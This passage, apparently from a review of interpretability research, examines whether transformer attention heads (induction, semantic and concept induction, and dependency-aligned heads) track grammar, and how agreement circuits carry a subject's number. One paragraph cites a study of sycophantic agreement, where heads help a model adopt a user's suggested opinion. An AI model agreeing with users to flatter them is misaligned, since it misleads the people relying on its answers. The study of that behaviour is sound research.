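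| First sentence | Next sentence | Strict copying promotes | Correct noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | The rescuer was the | author | lawyer |
| The lawyer saved the author. | The rescued person was the | author | author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | The rescuer was the | lawyer | lawyer |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | The rescued person was the | lawyer | author |

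When the question is about the agent, copying helps after a passive sentence and hurts after an active one. A model that relied on copying could therefore seem better at passives than at actives, and we could detect this only by also asking about the patient. If induction heads cause the errors, removing them should improve answers where copying gives the wrong noun and worsen answers where it gives the right one. Starting the first sentence with "Yesterday the lawyer" would be a useful control, because both nouns would then follow a lower-case "the".

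Studies of structural priming come close to this kind of test. Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after meeting it in an earlier sentence, called the prime. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) describes priming as the main method psycholinguists use to test whether people represent structure separately from other linguistic knowledge. In people, the effect can be stronger when the two sentences share words, which suggests that it depends partly on words.

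*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) finds similar effects in language models, where priming builds up over several primes, depends on how recent they are, and grows when the sentences share words or meanings. It also persists when the prime is in a different language, which strict induction can't easily explain because there are few identical tokens to match. With verbs like "give", however, models favour one of the two structures ("gave the book to her" and "gave her the book") more strongly, while people usually favour the other, so the models aren't simply imitating people.

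*Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) sets out a design that separates these influences in text that models generate. Its dataset of more than a million sentences includes one condition where the prime and target share no words and have little similarity in meaning, and another where the target reuses the prime's last animate noun. Priming in the first condition couldn't come from copying a repeated content word.

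Priming could still come from a looser kind of induction. After "The letter was written by the clerk. The author was saved", a strict induction head has no earlier "saved" to match. A head that treated "saved" and "written" as similar because both are participles could attend to the first "by" and make "by" more likely as the next word. Priming also measures which structure a model assigns higher probability to, not whether it represents who acted, so even a strong effect would not answer the questions in the table.

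There is some evidence that context can change where induction heads attend. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies sentences in which naming the same item twice can make sense. In the open model Llama-2-7b, known induction heads attended strongly to the item to be repeated when the context supported repeating it, but not in a control context. Surface form also mattered, since the heads were most active when the two sentences had the same word order. However, we can't tell from attention alone whether the heads were using grammar.

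### Heads that promote a word's grammatical partner

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, searched for heads that attend to one word and promote another word related to it. They studied three grammatical relations (subject and verb, verb and object, and modifier and the word it modifies) and seven relations between entities, such as "part of". In a dependency parse, one word governs the other, as a verb governs its subject. After "The lawyer saved the author", a subject head would therefore attend to "saved" and promote "lawyer".

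They scored each head with a relation index:

1. At each position where both words have already appeared, check whether the head gives its largest weight to the governing word, and whether that weight is more than 2.2 times the next largest. If not, skip this case.
2. Use the OV circuit to calculate a probability for every distinct token so far. Subtract the average of these probabilities and set negative results to zero.
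3. Divide the result for the dependent word by the total for all the tokens, and average over positions and word pairs.

In symbols, with p(t) as the probability of token t,

q(t) = max(0, p(t) − mean of p)

relation index = average of q(dependent) / Σ q(t)

Suppose a head at "author" attends to "saved" and gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.30, "author" 0.20, "saved" and "the" 0.10 each, and "The" 0.05. Subtracting the mean of 0.15 leaves 0.15 for "lawyer" and 0.05 for "author", the only two words above the mean. The index is then 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The published formula applies the OV matrix to the vector at the current position, but the explanation concerns what the head does with the word it attends to, so it is unclear which vector is intended.

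Ren and colleagues tested InternLM2-1.8B, a left-to-right model with 384 heads, on sentences from paragraphs paired with graphs of the entities they describe. The highest scores were close to 0.3 for subjects and objects and a little lower for modifiers. As a baseline, they replaced the dependent with the tenth token, and every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. One head in layer 2 was among the most active for all three relations.

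These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of grammar. Step 1 leaves out most cases, because Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 2.2, above which ratios were rare. An index of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a head finds the subject 30% of the time. The baseline also doesn't control for distance. In "The lawyer saved the author", the subject comes right before its verb, so a previous-token head could copy "lawyer" to the position of "saved", where a later head could read it without using grammar. A stronger baseline would use the word just before the verb in sentences where that word isn't the subject.

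In a passive sentence, even a head that follows the subject relation would promote the patient. The index also counts only positions after both words, so it measures how a head brings an earlier word back into the predictions, not how the model links the two words when it first processes them.

In their test on entity relations, Ren and colleagues replaced the entities with capital letters, so a head couldn't link them based on which words usually go together. They still found 5 to 15 heads for each relation. This suggests that the heads use information from the text, although that information could be the letters' order or the distance between them.

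A strict induction head has to pass both the prefix-matching test and the copying test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both. None of the ten heads most involved in adopting a user's opinion was among the seven, even though those ten help the model repeat an answer the user suggested.

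The relation index requires neither prefix matching nor copying. A semantic induction head can attend to a word that has appeared only once, and it promotes a different word from the one it attends to. It belongs to a wider class of heads that use relations between words in the context. A single head could be both a semantic induction head and an ordinary one, but Ren and colleagues show relation scores and copying scores only as neighbouring heatmaps and do not measure the overlap. They also did not ablate these heads to check whether the model's output depends on them.

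Ren and colleagues also trained a model from scratch and tracked its heads during training. Copying scores began to rise after about 200 steps. Some relation scores rose from the start and others only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, when the model began to solve few-shot classification tasks. They concluded that semantic induction heads are crucial to in-context learning. Shared timing is weak evidence for this, especially since they plotted only a sample of heads whose relation scores increased.

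Other researchers have extended the term in different ways. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) uses it for a multi-layer circuit that selects between learned rules about which earlier position determines the next token. A paper that reports "induction heads" may therefore be describing something other than the match-and-copy circuit.

### Copying a meaning instead of a token

Strict induction copies one token at a time, which is awkward for tasks such as translation, where a word and its translation may split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second set of heads that copy whole words or names. They call these "concept induction heads" and the familiar kind "token induction heads".

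The researchers used activation patching to distinguish heads that copy only the next token from heads that carry a whole word. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens, so that "waxwing" should come next. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so the model could not predict the word. They patched each head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the position just before "w", and measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w". A head that copies only the next token would promote "w", so a rise in "ax" suggests that the head carries the whole word.

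Feucht and colleagues scored attention heads in four open models, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, on copying tokens and on copying concepts. The two sets of top-scoring heads overlapped little. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the last token of the next word, where earlier layers have often gathered information about the whole word.

Ablation showed that Llama-2-7b used both concept heads and token heads. Removing concept heads made the model worse at translating words and finding synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense but did not impair it on the tasks that depend on meaning. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b.

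With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. In one example, it changed "comments to" into "comments on", moved a phrase to the end, and dropped the words "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The concept heads' output also works across languages. Feucht and colleagues recorded this output while Llama-2-7b translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted it into a prompt asking for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads, which represent the task, changed the output language but not the word being translated.

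This gives the model a way to copy "lawyer" or "author" as a meaning, but both meanings are present in "The lawyer saved the author" and in "The author saved the lawyer". To distinguish the two sentences, the model also needs to represent which person is the agent. The translation experiments don't test this because they present each word in isolation. Researchers could use the paraphrasing effect to test it by removing the token heads, asking the model to copy reversible sentences, and checking whether the paraphrase keeps the same agent when it switches between active and passive.

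### What models learn from English, word classes and brackets

Researchers can also separate induction from grammar by training models on text that has one but not the other. In pre-pretraining, they briefly train a model on a small, often artificial set of texts before its main training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used this method with four artificial languages in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Three consisted of brackets, and the fourth, a copy language, repeated each sequence exactly, as in "123123".

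The most useful artificial language was Shuffle-Dyck, in which every opening bracket must close but brackets of different types may cross, as in "([{])}". Its long-distance pairs resemble simplified grammatical dependencies. A one-billion-parameter model trained first on Shuffle-Dyck reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens in total. Artificial text that matched only the frequencies of short bracket sequences helped less.

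Hu and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Training on each of the four artificial languages improved a 160-million-parameter model's BLiMP accuracy, while an extra phase of ordinary English didn't. The copy language helped despite making the model worse at predicting English, so practice at copying may help with some grammatical judgements. The heads that mattered for Shuffle-Dyck also remained important for BLiMP after training on English.

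Fittschen, Messner and colleagues published new evidence about induction in *What Survives the Reset* in November 2026. They trained small "donor" models, each on one of English, German, Turkish, Shuffle-Dyck, or English text with every word replaced by its part of speech. Before the main training on English, they reset the tokeniser, input vectors and output layer, which removed everything tied to the donor's vocabulary. The models had 127 million parameters.

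After 10 million words of English, the best English donors had lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 45% compared with a random start. German and Turkish donors lowered it by 35% and 37%, part-of-speech donors by 20%, and Shuffle-Dyck donors by 11%. Since German and Turkish donors did nearly as well as English ones, most of the benefit can't have come from knowledge of English words.

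Induction heads explain much of the difference. The English and part-of-speech donors had already formed them, and the new models kept using them at the same positions in the network. Randomly initialized models needed roughly 15 to 30 million words to form their own, and the advantage of starting from those donors shrank as they did. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction heads, and models that started from it formed them no earlier than randomly initialized models.

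Fittschen and colleagues then tested the circuit directly by copying the English donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words, this model had 79% of the full donor's advantage. With six random heads in place of the circuit's heads, it had 37%. When they gave the circuit new random weights inside the donor, only 6% of the advantage remained.

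They also built the circuit by hand from measurements of how the donor handled random tokens, without copying any of its weights. That model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The hand-built heads match tokens by identity and contain no information about subjects, verbs or word classes. Nearly all of the early benefit of training on English could therefore come from a general copying mechanism.

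The part-of-speech result might look like a link between grammar and induction, but repetition offers a simpler explanation. Tags such as "determiner" and "noun" follow each other again and again. Aoyama and colleagues estimated how much repetition induction heads need. If F is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier one and R is how often the same token follows as before, their fitted boundary is

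R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the same token needs to follow a repeated token about 37% of the time when 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time when only 1% are. Aoyama and colleagues also gave some artificial languages categories of words that behave alike, as nouns and verbs do. These categories made a difference only near these thresholds, and the heads formed without them when there was enough reliable repetition. In Shuffle-Dyck, the next bracket is often chosen at random, so repeated pairs are probably too unreliable for the heads to form.

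The bracket language still helped in other ways. Its advantage peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads. After 300 million words, the best Shuffle-Dyck donor led with a perplexity of 32.2, against 32.9 for the matching English donor and 33.2 for a random start. So some of what a model learns from nested or crossing pairs seems to be separate from induction, and may last longer.

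Neither study shows that this other knowledge is grammar. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity. Hu and colleagues tested grammar, but they used different models and didn't track induction heads. The benefits of bracket training also varied with model size, tokeniser and language in a 2026 replication that Fittschen and colleagues cite.

### The sudden appearance of syntactic attention

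Heads that follow grammatical links can also appear abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models and measured how often the strongest attention between words matched a dependency parse, regardless of the type of link. This rate rose sharply during a short period of training, as the loss fell steeply. Accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical knowledge, then jumped while the loss was still falling.

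To see whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over grammatically linked word pairs, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

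| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. This is stronger evidence than shared timing, but the penalty also blocks any other useful information that passes between linked words. The penalised model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it had other ways to judge many sentences. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP accuracy and made the model much worse overall. Across ordinary training runs, models with more syntactic attention weren't reliably better.

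The resemblance to induction heads is therefore mainly in the training curve, where an attention pattern appears suddenly and an ability follows. Chen and colleagues didn't test for induction, and their models see words on both sides. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured both syntactic attention and prefix matching in left-to-right models. Syntactic attention rose before performance on BLiMP improved, and prefix matching rose before in-context learning improved. On three of four datasets, both changes happened near the point in training where the models' predictions best matched human reading times. Because the two changes happened so close together, their timing can't show whether one depends on the other.

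Weakening induction during training is a more direct test, and Şahin and colleagues provide a partial one with a model trained to suppress copying. It averaged 39.8% on the four few-shot tasks they class as linguistic, compared with 30.3% for the normal model, so strong copying may even have hurt performance. But these tasks measure learning from examples, so they don't show whether the model could still link a verb to its subject within a sentence.

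## Attention heads that line up with grammatical dependencies

The simplest way for a model to link a verb to its subject would be through a head that attends directly from one to the other. Researchers have searched for such heads since 2018 by comparing attention weights with dependency parses.

### The strongest-attention test

The test treats each head as a very simple parser. For every word, researchers find the other word that receives the head's largest weight and check whether a dependency links the two. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, define the score for one type of link as

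accuracy = (links where the largest weight from word i falls on word j) / (all links of that type)

Most studies calculate this separately for each direction, because a subject can attend to its verb without the verb attending back. If a word is split into several tokens, these studies add up the weights going to its tokens and average the weights coming from them.

"The author was saved by the lawyer" has six links under Universal Dependencies. Each "the" attaches to its noun, "by" attaches to "lawyer", and "author", "was" and "lawyer" all attach to "saved". Suppose a head always attends to the previous word:

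| Word | Word it attends to | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
| author | The | determiner |
| was | author | none |
| saved | was | passive auxiliary |
| by | saved | none |
| the | by | none |
| lawyer | the | determiner |

This head uses no grammar but finds half the links. It scores 100% on determiners and passive auxiliaries, and 0% on passive subjects and agents. In "The lawyer saved the author", it finds three of the four links, including the subject. A good subject score on mostly active text may therefore only reflect that English subjects often come right before their verbs.

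The annotation scheme also affects the score. In the older Stanford Dependencies, "by" attaches to "saved" and "lawyer" attaches to "by", so the same head would find four of the six links in the passive sentence.

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the share of each head's attention in GPT-2 small that connects words linked by a grammatical dependency. The highest score, 0.42, came from a head that attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, though they had expected heads that attend by position to score low. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being linked, so position alone accounts for the score.

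Researchers therefore compare heads with a positional baseline. For each type of link, they find the most common distance and direction between the two words and always guess that position. If 40% of objects come two words after their verb, a head has to find well over 40% of objects to suggest that it uses more than this fixed distance. Even beating the baseline doesn't rule out a mixture of simple rules, such as attending to the nearest noun on the left.

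### Results from translation models, BERT and RoBERTa

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They focused on the encoder, which read the English sentence using six layers of eight heads that could attend in both directions. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy on subjects, objects, adjectives or adverbs was at least 10% higher than the positional baseline.

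Some heads easily passed the test for subjects and objects. Adjectives were harder because they usually come right before their nouns, so the baseline was already high. In the English–Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head for attending from nouns to their adjectives scored 74% against a baseline of 72%.

Scores also depended on the training text. The best head attending from verbs to subjects scored 45% in the WMT model and 77% in a model trained on film and television subtitles. About 53% of subjects in the subtitles were first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT. Voita and colleagues suggest that this variety in grammatical person makes the subject more important for choosing the right Russian verb form, but they didn't test the idea.

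In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the test on the 144 heads of BERT-base, using hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One head attended from objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against a baseline of 40.0%. Another attended from determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 51.7%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, almost the same as the baseline of 70.2%.

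In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on the larger version of BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer on more data. Each large model has 384 heads, so the best one could score well by luck. As a second control, they also tested a BERT with random weights. Its best head found only 16.8% of subjects and 12.9% of objects, so luck explains little of the trained models' results.

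The table compares the best heads for subjects and objects, with the positional baseline after each score. All figures are percentages.

| Study and model | Direction of attention | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | verb to noun | 45 / 35 | 78 / 41 |
| Voita and colleagues, WMT | noun to verb | 52 / 35 | 73 / 41 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | verb to noun | 77 / 45 | 61 / 46 |
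| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | noun to verb | 70 / 45 | 84 / 46 |
| Clark and colleagues, BERT base | noun to verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 86.8 / 40.0 |
| Htut and colleagues, BERT large | direction ignored | 60.7 / 40.4 | 86.4 / 40.5 |
| Htut and colleagues, RoBERTa large | direction ignored | 50.2 / 40.4 | 69.3 / 40.5 |

BERT's attention heads are much better at identifying objects than subjects. In BERT large, the positional baselines for objects and subjects are nearly identical, so the gap isn't simply due to objects being easier to find by position. Even the best subject head in either version of BERT misses about four subjects in ten.

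None of these studies lists a separate score for passive subjects in its main results. The closest is Clark and colleagues' score for the passive auxiliary, the link between "was" and "saved". One head in layer 4 attended from the auxiliary to the participle with 82.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 40.5%. This link could help a model recognise a passive, but it doesn't identify the subject or the agent. The same head was the best for ordinary auxiliaries, adjectives and nouns that modify other nouns. All of these usually come shortly before the word they attach to, so the head may follow a pattern that isn't specific to passives.

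A head that scores high on subjects may not do so in passives either. In a passive with "be", the auxiliary separates the subject from the participle, so a head that relies on the two being adjacent would fail.

### Specialist heads, but no complete parser

No single attention head in BERT-base does well on all types of grammatical dependency. The best one finds the governing word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word in the sentence.

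Htut and colleagues tried a more forgiving method. They searched for the tree that connected all the words with the greatest total weight, instead of taking each word's largest weight separately. They also gave the algorithm the root of the correct parse. Even so, the best trees were only slightly better than a chain that links each word to the next. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe a similar result from 2018, when Raganato and Tiedemann built trees from single heads in translation encoders. The best reached 38.87%, compared with 35.08% for the chain.

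The information seems to be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine them, using

p(word i governs word j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ wₖ aₖ(i, j) + uₖ aₖ(j, i) ] )

where aₖ(i, j) is head k's attention from word i to word j, and wₖ and uₖ are learned weights. This classifier found 61% of governing words. A version that could also adjust the weights for each pair of words reached 77%. With attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, that version reached only 30%, and a classifier given the words and the distances between them, but no attention, reached 58%. The attention patterns therefore contain a lot of grammatical information, but the classifier had to learn from annotated sentences how to combine them. This doesn't show that later layers of BERT combine them in the same way.

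An attention head can also follow a grammatical relation but differ from the annotation. In a phrase such as "the lawyer's book", the annotators attached "lawyer" to "book", but one BERT head attended to "book" from the possessive ending "'s". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which gave the head 80.5% accuracy on possessives. They point out that BERT never saw the annotation scheme during training, so nothing in its training required it to follow all of the scheme's conventions.

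### Repeating the test on left-to-right models

These results come from models that can attend in both directions. A 2025 review, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, calls heads that specialise in syntactic relations "amply shown", but four of the five studies it cites for this claim are from 2018 and 2019.

In left-to-right models, only the later word in a pair can attend to the earlier one, so Aoyama and Wilcox adapted the test by also counting the attention a word receives from later words. A word near the end of a long text divides its attention among many more positions than a word near the start, but they found that rescaling the weights to correct for this imbalance made little difference.

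In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They looked at both single links and short chains. In "He sat on the chair", a single link called *obl* joins "sat" to "chair", and another called *case* joins "chair" to "on". The chain *obl+case* therefore joins "sat" to "on". Similarly, the chain *nmod+case* joins the noun "book" to "of" in "a book of science".

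To check the effect of position, Sashida and colleagues also calculated the scores without pairs of neighbouring words. The table shows the best head's accuracy in percent, with the score excluding these pairs in brackets.

| Link or chain | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *obl* | 40.5 (40.7) | 31.1 (31.4) | 26.6 (26.2) |
| *obl+case* | 71.1 (56.6) | 69.5 (48.8) | 62.6 (56.3) |
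| *nmod+case* | 76.4 (37.3) | 82.9 (41.5) | 78.8 (44.0) |

The drop for *nmod+case* is large because a noun and the preposition after it are usually neighbours. Excluding neighbours removed 5,861 of the 6,883 pairs. About half of the *obl+case* pairs were also neighbours, but the best heads still found around half of the rest.

The *obl+case* result could matter for passives, because the same kind of chain joins "saved" to "by" in "saved by the lawyer". A head could find this connection more easily than the one between "saved" and "lawyer", and a later head could then use "by" to identify the agent. The difference between a link and a chain depends partly on the annotation scheme, though, since Stanford Dependencies treat the connection between "saved" and "by" as a single link.

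The nine types of grammatical link that Sashida and colleagues chose for their comparison don't include the subject or object relation. Their study supports the general finding that attention heads in modern left-to-right models align with grammar, but it can't show whether the 2019 scores for subjects and objects still hold.

"Was" and "by" are function words, a class that also includes determiners and conjunctions. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on English Wikipedia and searched for the heads that attend most strongly to function words. A few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of this attention.

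Yang and colleagues trained another model on text that kept the positions of function words but shuffled which word appeared in each. This model spread its attention to function words across many more heads, and accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs, fell from 72.7% to 67.0%. Concentrated attention therefore seems to develop when function words reliably signal the structure around them. Heads that concentrate on function words aren't necessarily tracking dependencies, because the researchers counted attention to any function word, whether or not a dependency linked it to the current word.

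### Early and middle layers

In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the best heads for the relations Clark and colleagues list are all in layers 4 to 9. The best subject and object heads are both in layer 8. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2's attention also aligned most with dependencies in its middle layers. Determiners and auxiliaries received more attention in lower layers, and subjects received more in deeper ones. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that every encoder layer except the first contained syntactic heads in Voita and colleagues' translation models.

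Many heads in the earliest layers attend by position, which Vig and Belinkov suggest explains the low alignment there. Positional attention can also raise scores in the middle layers, where GPT-2's best-aligned head attends to the previous token. Some of the alignment peak in those layers may therefore come from word order.

Recent studies of internal vectors give a less consistent picture. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover the distance between words in a parse tree. The probes worked best at the 9th of 13 points in DeBERTa and the 30th of 46 in ModernBERT, both of which attend in both directions. In the left-to-right model GPT-J-6B, the best point was the 8th of 29, much closer to the input. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched the outputs of attention and MLPs for individual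 numbers that respond to grammatical errors, and found few in the middle layers.

The evidence suggests that attention from subjects and objects to their verbs is more prominent in middle layers than in early ones. This evidence is weaker for left-to-right models, where the GPT-J result suggests an earlier peak. Early layers could still be essential even if their heads don't match dependencies, just as previous-token heads are essential to the standard induction circuit.

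### Whether a model uses what its heads attend to

Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). As Clark and colleagues summarise it, attention weights often disagree with other measures of which words matter to a prediction. Researchers can also often change the weights substantially without changing the prediction. If that were true of a head that attends from "saved" to "author", we could learn little from its attention map about why the model gave a particular answer.

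Clark and colleagues reply that they study what a model has learned, not why it makes a given prediction. In their view, a head that has learned to find objects is interesting even if some tasks don't use it. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it leaves open whether the head affects the output.

The largest weight on a word can also be very small. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half the attention goes to the separator tokens that mark the end of each piece of text, and the test ignores these tokens. If a head gave 0.94 of its attention to separators, 0.04 to the subject and 0.02 to the other words, the test would count this as a success. Clark and colleagues report that including the separators barely changes the accuracy of most heads, so such cases probably aren't common among their best results. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 goes to the first token,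 which they also excluded.

The test can also underestimate a model. Htut and colleagues conclude that attention weights may not reveal much of the syntax that BERT-style models have learned, since other tests detect more of it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that how well a probe recovers syntax from a model's vectors does not explain how well the model does on targeted grammar tests.

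A stronger reply to Jain and Wallace is to change the heads and measure the effect. Voita and colleagues did this by multiplying each encoder head's output by a gate that could close completely. They then continued training with the loss

total loss = translation loss + λ Σ (1 − P(gateᵢ = 0))

The second term is the expected number of open gates, so a larger λ leaves fewer heads. They froze the decoder, which generates the translation, so that it couldn't take over the encoder's work.

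Most heads were unnecessary. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the WMT model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, by only 0.15. The subtitle model's score fell by 0.25 when only four heads were left. Heads with positional or syntactic roles were removed last. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that the share of syntactic heads rose from 17% to 40% after three quarters of the heads were removed.

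This is good evidence that attending to grammatical partners helps with translation. It is weaker evidence about what the original heads did, because the encoder kept learning as heads were removed. Some positional heads began to track dependencies during the removal, so the surviving heads didn't always have the same function as before.

Sashida and colleagues flattened the attention of selected heads without training the model further. They kept the weight on the first token and shared the rest equally among the other available positions. For example, weights of 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05 would become 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. This removes a head's preference for particular words but leaves its OV circuit unchanged.

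They ranked GPT-2 XL's heads by how well they matched *obl* and *obl+case*, and flattened the top 10% for each. They tested the model on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for *obl* | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for *obl+case* | 4.81 | 25.17 |
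| Both groups | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Sashida and colleagues report that all these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. GPT-2 XL clearly depends on where the selected heads attend, but not necessarily because they follow grammar. About half of the *obl+case* pairs are neighbours, so the top group could include previous-token heads. Flattening those would disrupt induction. The missing word in LAMBADA often appears earlier in the passage, so this could explain why accuracy fell so much more there than on BLiMP. Repeating the experiment after removing the strongest previous-token heads from the group would help to test this explanation.

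Aoyama and Wilcox instead intervened during training, penalizing syntactic attention as Chen and colleagues had done with BERT. In two-layer GPT-2 models with a weak penalty, syntactic attention rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. A stronger penalty prevented nearly all of the rise. The weak penalty lowered BLiMP scores, and the strong one lowered them further. This extends the BERT result to left-to-right models, though here too the penalty may block more than syntactic attention.

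Yang and colleagues tested whether models use function words by blocking all attention to and from them. This significantly lowered BLiMP accuracy in the model trained on ordinary English, although the effects varied between training runs. Deleting the words lowered accuracy more, which suggests that their positions provide information even when their identity is hidden from the model.

Broad scores like these can't show what a head contributes to a particular grammatical decision. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues for causal tests on individual heads. Subject–verb agreement suits these tests because changing the subject's number should change the verb predictably. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses activation patching to find the heads responsible for agreement.

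## How the subject's number reaches the verb

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are" rather than "is". The nearest noun is singular, so copying its number gives the wrong verb. The model must store the number of "keys", carry it past the distractor "cabinet", and use it to favour "are".

A left-to-right model has to finish all three before the verb appears. It predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", so a head that attends from "are" back to "keys" acts too late to affect the choice. The choice depends on the information that reaches the last word before the verb, which the dependency tests in the previous section don't measure.

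Speakers who hear "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are", matching the verb to "cabinets" instead of "key". Psycholinguists call this error agreement attraction. According to *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), readers also slow down less at a verb that disagrees with its subject when another noun matches the verb's number.

Distractor nouns affect models too. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-2's preference for the right verb weakened when a phrase such as "behind the cars" came after the subject. The preference didn't weaken after "openly and deliberately", which has the same number of words, so the extra noun rather than the distance seems to weaken it.

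A verb agrees with its subject, whether or not the subject is the agent. In "The authors were saved by the lawyer", "were" agrees with "the authors", the patient. Studying an agreement circuit can therefore show how a model tracks the subject of a sentence, but not how it identifies the agent.

### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed account of all three jobs. It covers Pythia models, a family of open left-to-right models with copies saved throughout training. One had a billion parameters and 16 layers of 8 heads. The others were ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random seed, which helped to separate general patterns from chance effects in a single run.

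The test sentences were minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Only the subject's number changed within a pair, while the distractor was singular in some pairs and plural in others. The researchers used 400 pairs to search for components and another 192 to test them. They compared the probabilities of "is", "was" and "has" with those of "are", "were" and "have", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right form in both sentences.

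They call the strength of this preference the agreement gap:

G = average of log [ p(verb that fits the first sentence) / p(verb that fits the second) ]

Let G₁ be the gap when the model processes the first sentence and G₂ the gap when it processes the second. A good model has a positive G₁ and a negative G₂. The two scores for a component, or for a group of components, are then

necessity = (G₁ − G_avg) / G₁

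sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swap) / (G₁ − G₂)

Both interventions take place while the model processes the first sentence. G_avg is the gap after mean ablation, and G_swap is the gap after activation patching from the second sentence.

In the finished billion-parameter model, G₁ was 3.48 and G₂ was −3.48. Since e^3.48 is about 32, the right verb was typically 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Mean ablation of the final circuit lowered the gap to 0.76, or about 2 to 1:

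necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78

Patching the circuit instead moved the gap to −2.29, which made the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the right one:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83

The patch had 83% of the effect that changing the subject in the text would have. The rest of the model keeps running during the patch, so this doesn't mean the circuit alone could produce 83% of the effect.

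### The carrying head changes during training

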